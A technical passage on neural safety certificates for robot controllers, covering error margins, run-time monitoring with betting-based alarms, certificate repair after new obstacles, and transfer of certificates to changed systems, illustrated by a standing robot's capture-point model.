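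Tests are more practical than proofs for larger systems. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) notes that growth in system size affects falsification much less than verification. Learned adversaries already work on complete walking robots, while the slowest check by Ren and colleagues took 8.6 hours for a system with six state variables and a certificate of 24 neurons. It makes sense to run a falsifier before attempting a proof, since a single fall from a state that the certificate was meant to cover would make the attempt pointless.

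## When the model is wrong: margins, monitoring and repair

A certificate is valid only for the equations used in its proof. Simulators use different equations, so a proof for a hybrid model with instantaneous impacts does not carry over to MuJoCo's softened contact. Real robots differ from both. An engineer can include a margin for such errors in the proof. Errors larger than this margin require monitoring the robot as it runs, and sometimes repairing the policy or the certificate.

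### How wrong the standing robot's model can be

Take the standing robot with policy weights of 1.5 and the certificate h = 0.0064 − ξ², which covers ±0.08 metres. Suppose someone leans on its back with a steady force F that the model leaves out. If the robot has mass m, the force adds F/m to the body's acceleration. Since ξ = c + v/ω, it adds F/(mω) to the speed of the capture point:

dξ/dt = 3(ξ − p) + d, with d = F/(3m)

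At ξ = 0.08 the policy puts the centre of pressure at 0.1, so dξ/dt = −0.06 + d. The capture point stays in the region if d is at most 0.06 metres per second. For a 60-kilogram robot, that limit corresponds to a force of about 11 newtons, slightly more than the weight of a litre of water. Further inside the region, the push can make h fall, but with α = 1, h never falls faster than the barrier condition allows.

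Now suppose nobody pushes, but the toe is softer than the model assumes and the foot can shift the pressure only to 0.07. At ξ = 0.08,

dξ/dt = 3(0.08 − 0.07) = 0.03

The capture point drifts outwards and dh/dt is −0.0048, below the required minimum of zero, so the proof no longer holds. The centre of pressure falls 0.03 metres short, which changes dξ/dt by 0.09 metres per second, more than the 0.06 that the certificate can tolerate. The limit beyond which the robot cannot recover has moved from 0.1 to 0.07 metres, so it can no longer recover from the outermost centimetre of the certified region. A robot that starts at 0.08 falls in less than 0.9 seconds. One that starts within ±0.05 still stays up, but this certificate no longer proves that it will.

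### A barrier condition with room for error

In general, let the real velocity of the state be f(x, π(x)) + e, where the error e has length at most E. Such an error can change dh/dt by at most ‖∇h‖E, so the certificate remains valid if

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) − ‖∇h(x)‖E ≥ −αh(x) at every state with h(x) ≥ 0

At the edge of the standing robot's region, the gradient has length 0.16, so 0.0096 − 0.16E ≥ 0 again gives E ≤ 0.06. In discrete time, if the predicted next state is wrong by at most E and h changes by at most K per unit of distance, the condition is h(predicted next state) − KE ≥ (1 − α)h(x). This condition keeps the original region, whereas input-to-state safe filters accept a larger safe set when there are errors.

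A smaller region often tolerates a larger error. For a region of ±r, with r between 0.067 and 0.1, the standing robot can withstand a push of 3(0.1 − r) metres per second at the edge. This tolerance is zero at ±0.1 and rises to 0.1 metres per second at ±0.067. Shrinking the region further to ±0.05 lowers the tolerance to 0.075 metres per second, because the policy corrects small deviations more weakly.

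E is hard to find because it has to bound the error at every state in the region, and comparing a robot with its simulator measures the error only at the recorded states. Work on simulation-gap functions, such as *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) and *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026), aims to quantify this mismatch. For a walking robot, the error briefly becomes very large whenever the real foot lands slightly earlier than the simulated one. A single E large enough to cover these moments would probably rule out any useful certificate.

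### Checking only the states the robot visits

A run-time monitor checks the certificate's conditions along the robot's actual path instead of over a whole region. The simplest version needs neither the policy network nor the equations of motion. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, estimate dh/dt from the difference between two successive values of h. Their monitor issues a warning if the estimate is too low or h is negative.

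Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, add a small formal check ahead of the robot. At every control step, their monitor does the following:

1. It calculates a set containing every state the robot could reach within a chosen lookahead time, given the limits on its actions.
2. If the set contains no unsafe state, the check ends.
3. Otherwise, it finds the edge of the certified region between the present state and an unsafe one. It then checks the barrier conditions on the linear pieces of the network that this edge crosses within the set.
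4. If a condition fails, the monitor issues a warning and can hand control to a backup controller.

The check must finish before the next observation and cover enough time for the backup to act. With an observation every 0.1 seconds and a backup that needs 2 seconds, each check has to cover 2.2 seconds.

The test system, a satellite approaching another, had six state variables. A conventional verifier took 50 seconds to verify a certificate network with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with four layers of 8. It produced no result within two hours for a network with eight layers of 16. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when looking 20 seconds ahead, and it found violations in the eight-layer certificate.

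For the largest network, which the verifier had already shown to be invalid, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead. A longer lookahead also covers more states that the satellite would never have visited, so the higher count doesn't mean more runs were in danger. The method calculates the set in step 1 from the equations of motion. If those equations are wrong by more than the calculation allows for, the real satellite may leave the set.

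### Monitoring a condition on an average

A supermartingale certificate V limits only the expected change per step, so V can rise on a single step by chance even when the certificate is valid. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore accumulate evidence by betting. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step, it stakes a share λ of its wealth on V rising by more than the certificate allows. After the step, it multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW, where W is the excess rise, scaled so that it is never below −1. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can increase the expected wealth. By Ville's inequality, if the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%.

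In one of their examples, a robot at each step either moves 0.01 units towards its target or, with probability 1/4, slips back by the same distance. V is the distance to the target. A slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4, so with a stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If a slope raises the probability of slipping to 1/2, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps. If the probability rises to only 26%, reaching 20 takes about 11,000 steps even with the best fixed stake.

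The experiments also show that small violations are hard to detect. The table gives results for three simulated control systems, with 50 runs per row. One monitor weights all past observations equally, while the other gives more weight to observations from states near the current one. The delays listed are for the second monitor.

| System and change | Alarms, equal weights | Alarms, nearby states favoured | Median delay in steps |
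|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 0 | 50 | 732 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 34 | 28,507 |
| Linear system, control input 5% too weak | 19 | 16 | fewer than half detected |
| Linear system, control input 20% too weak | 50 | 50 | 2,264 |

In Building and Tanks, the condition fails in only part of the state space. Elsewhere V falls by more than required, which hides the violation from a monitor that weights all states equally. Giacobbe and colleagues also tested 16 neural policies under changed dynamics, with certificates from Badings and colleagues' method. A monitor that gave more weight to nearby states raised alarms in 43% of runs, compared with 11% for equal weights. Only the 732-step delay in the table would fit into a standard Hopper run.

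An engineer can get earlier alarms by accepting more false ones. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, vary the alarm threshold over a run. For a 400-step run, starting the threshold at about 7 and letting it rise to 20 makes early alarms easier to trigger, but raises the bound on the chance of a false alarm from 5% to almost 14%. They prove that no threshold fixed in advance can drop below 20 at any step and still guarantee 5% in every case. The guarantee applies to each run separately, so a robot that makes 100 runs a day could average five false alarms a day even with a valid certificate.

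### Warnings that come too late

An alarm from these betting monitors is evidence against the certificate, but it does not predict that the robot is about to fall. For the standing robot with the soft toe, even a monitor that checks the barrier condition exactly warns too late. As long as ξ is below 0.07, the policy still moves the capture point back, so h rises and every check passes. With α = 1, the condition first fails at ξ = 0.0726, beyond the new point of no return. A smaller α moves the alarm closer to 0.07 but never below it. After the alarm, the robot has about 1.3 seconds until it counts as fallen. Taking a step might save it, but shifting the pressure under its foot cannot.

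A monitor that compares the robot's motion with the model's prediction could warn earlier. At ξ = 0.06, the model predicts that the capture point moves back at 0.09 metres per second, but it actually moves back at 0.03. The error has reached 0.06 metres per second, the most the certificate tolerates, a centimetre before the point of no return. However, this monitor can detect an error only if the robot has been in a region where the model is wrong. Within ±0.046 metres, the policy never commands more pressure than the foot can deliver, so the model's predictions are exact. A hard shove could move the capture point from there to 0.075 metres, past the point of no return, before the monitor detects any error.

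Henzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that a backup controller may not react in time near the edge of the certified region. Yu and colleagues propose a second monitor that estimates how soon the robot could leave the certified region or become unsafe, assuming a limit on its acceleration. This can give an earlier warning, but the warning may still come too late if the robot is already in a state from which it cannot recover.

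### Retraining where the monitor finds violations

Yu and colleagues add the states that triggered their monitor's warnings to the training data, then retrain the policy and certificate together. They tested this on a simulated delivery drone with eight state variables, flying among 1,024 others. After they monitored 1,000 runs and retrained, the drone spent 99.13% of its time outside the unsafe set, up from 93.99%. Retraining only on states where a collision had occurred reached 96.61%, despite using more new states (878 instead of 548). Checking the certificate's conditions therefore identified useful training data that collisions alone did not.

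The repaired certificate was still invalid. Its condition on dh/dt held only about 91% of the time, up from 45%. The certificate must also have been non-negative at some unsafe states, because the drone never left the region certified as safe but was in the unsafe set for 0.87% of the time, or about one second per two-minute run. Yu and colleagues state that their method gives no guarantee for repaired policies, and they recommend it for policies that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

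Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, do obtain a proof, but for a different problem. Their dynamics are known and unchanged, and the change is a new obstacle. They draw a box around the obstacle, keep the old policy and certificate outside it, and look for a new certificate inside in three stages:

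1. They keep the policy and change only the last layer of the certificate network. The output is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the barrier conditions are linear in the new weights and a linear program can find them.
2. If no such weights exist, they adjust the policy as well.
3. If that also fails, they retrain both networks, but only for the box.

The conditions hold at each grid point with a margin, based on Lipschitz constants, that covers the states between grid points. The two certificates must also be compatible, so whenever the robot crosses the edge of the box, h after the step must be at least (1 − α) times h before it, even though the two values come from different functions.

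The table gives the time in seconds for the first three new obstacles on four benchmark systems.

| System | Original certificate | First obstacle | Second | Third | Full retraining for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 617 | 68 | 14 | 14 | 1,516 |
| B2 | 685 | 50 | 54 | 11 | 1,310 |
| Mountain Car | 796 | 322 | 29 | 29 | 1,114 |
| Pendulum | 1,260 | 932 | 83 | 86 | failed within 2 hours |

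Lv and colleagues report an average speedup of 17.3 times, but the average covers only the three cases where full retraining succeeded, with speedups of about 22, 26 and 3.5. Full retraining failed on every system from the second obstacle on. The size of the box also mattered on Mountain Car and Pendulum, where a box 40% smaller than the default left too little room for a repair and one 40% larger required local retraining.

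This method would not help the robot with the soft toe until an engineer corrected the foot's limit in the equations from 0.1 to 0.07. With the limit at 0.1, the old certificate satisfies every condition, so there is nothing to repair. After the correction, the repair is simple, because h = 0.0036 − ξ², which covers ±0.06, is valid for the same policy and leaves a margin of 0.03 metres per second.

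### Using a certificate on a changed system

Some changes require no repair. The standing robot's equation does not contain its mass, and its height enters only through the factor ω. A taller or heavier robot with the same feet can therefore use the same certificate, provided it calculates ξ with its own ω and reacts quickly enough. A robot with shorter feet may not be able to use it.

Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, ask when a control barrier function (CBF) for one obstacle also works for others. They describe the vehicle's state relative to the obstacle, for example by distance and closing speed. The transfer is valid if these coordinates and the action determine how the coordinates change.

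Coordinates that leave out the obstacle's direction fail this test for an aircraft that hovers and moves in a vertical plane. When the aircraft approaches an obstacle from below, it can brake only by cutting thrust and letting gravity slow it, but from above it can use its engine. The coordinates are the same in both cases, even though the available braking differs. In simulated fast approaches from below, braking alone could have prevented a collision from 65 starts. The aircraft still collided from 16 of them with a CBF that left out the direction, and from 5 with one that included it. If some information is missing but its possible values are known, the transfer is still valid when the CBF condition holds for the worst of those values.

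The theorem assumes the same vehicle, stationary spherical obstacles and a single action that satisfies the conditions for all obstacles at once. It applies only while the vehicle stays in the checked region. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, Bhave and Khound checked the conditions only at sampled states. With the CBF, the quadrotor had no collisions in 576 runs from rest on 48 maps, half of which they had not used during development. These runs also relied on an uncertified check of each action and an emergency brake. Without the check, five of the 576 runs ended in a collision.

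*On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) addresses changes in the dynamics by relating the old and new systems through a simulation function, which measures the mismatch between their states. A margin added to the old CBF must compensate for this mismatch. For example, if a full humanoid's capture point provably stayed within 1 centimetre of the pendulum model's, keeping the model's capture point within ±0.08 metres would keep the humanoid's within ±0.09 metres. Someone would still have to prove the 1 centimetre bound for a body with dozens of state variables and feet that touch the ground.
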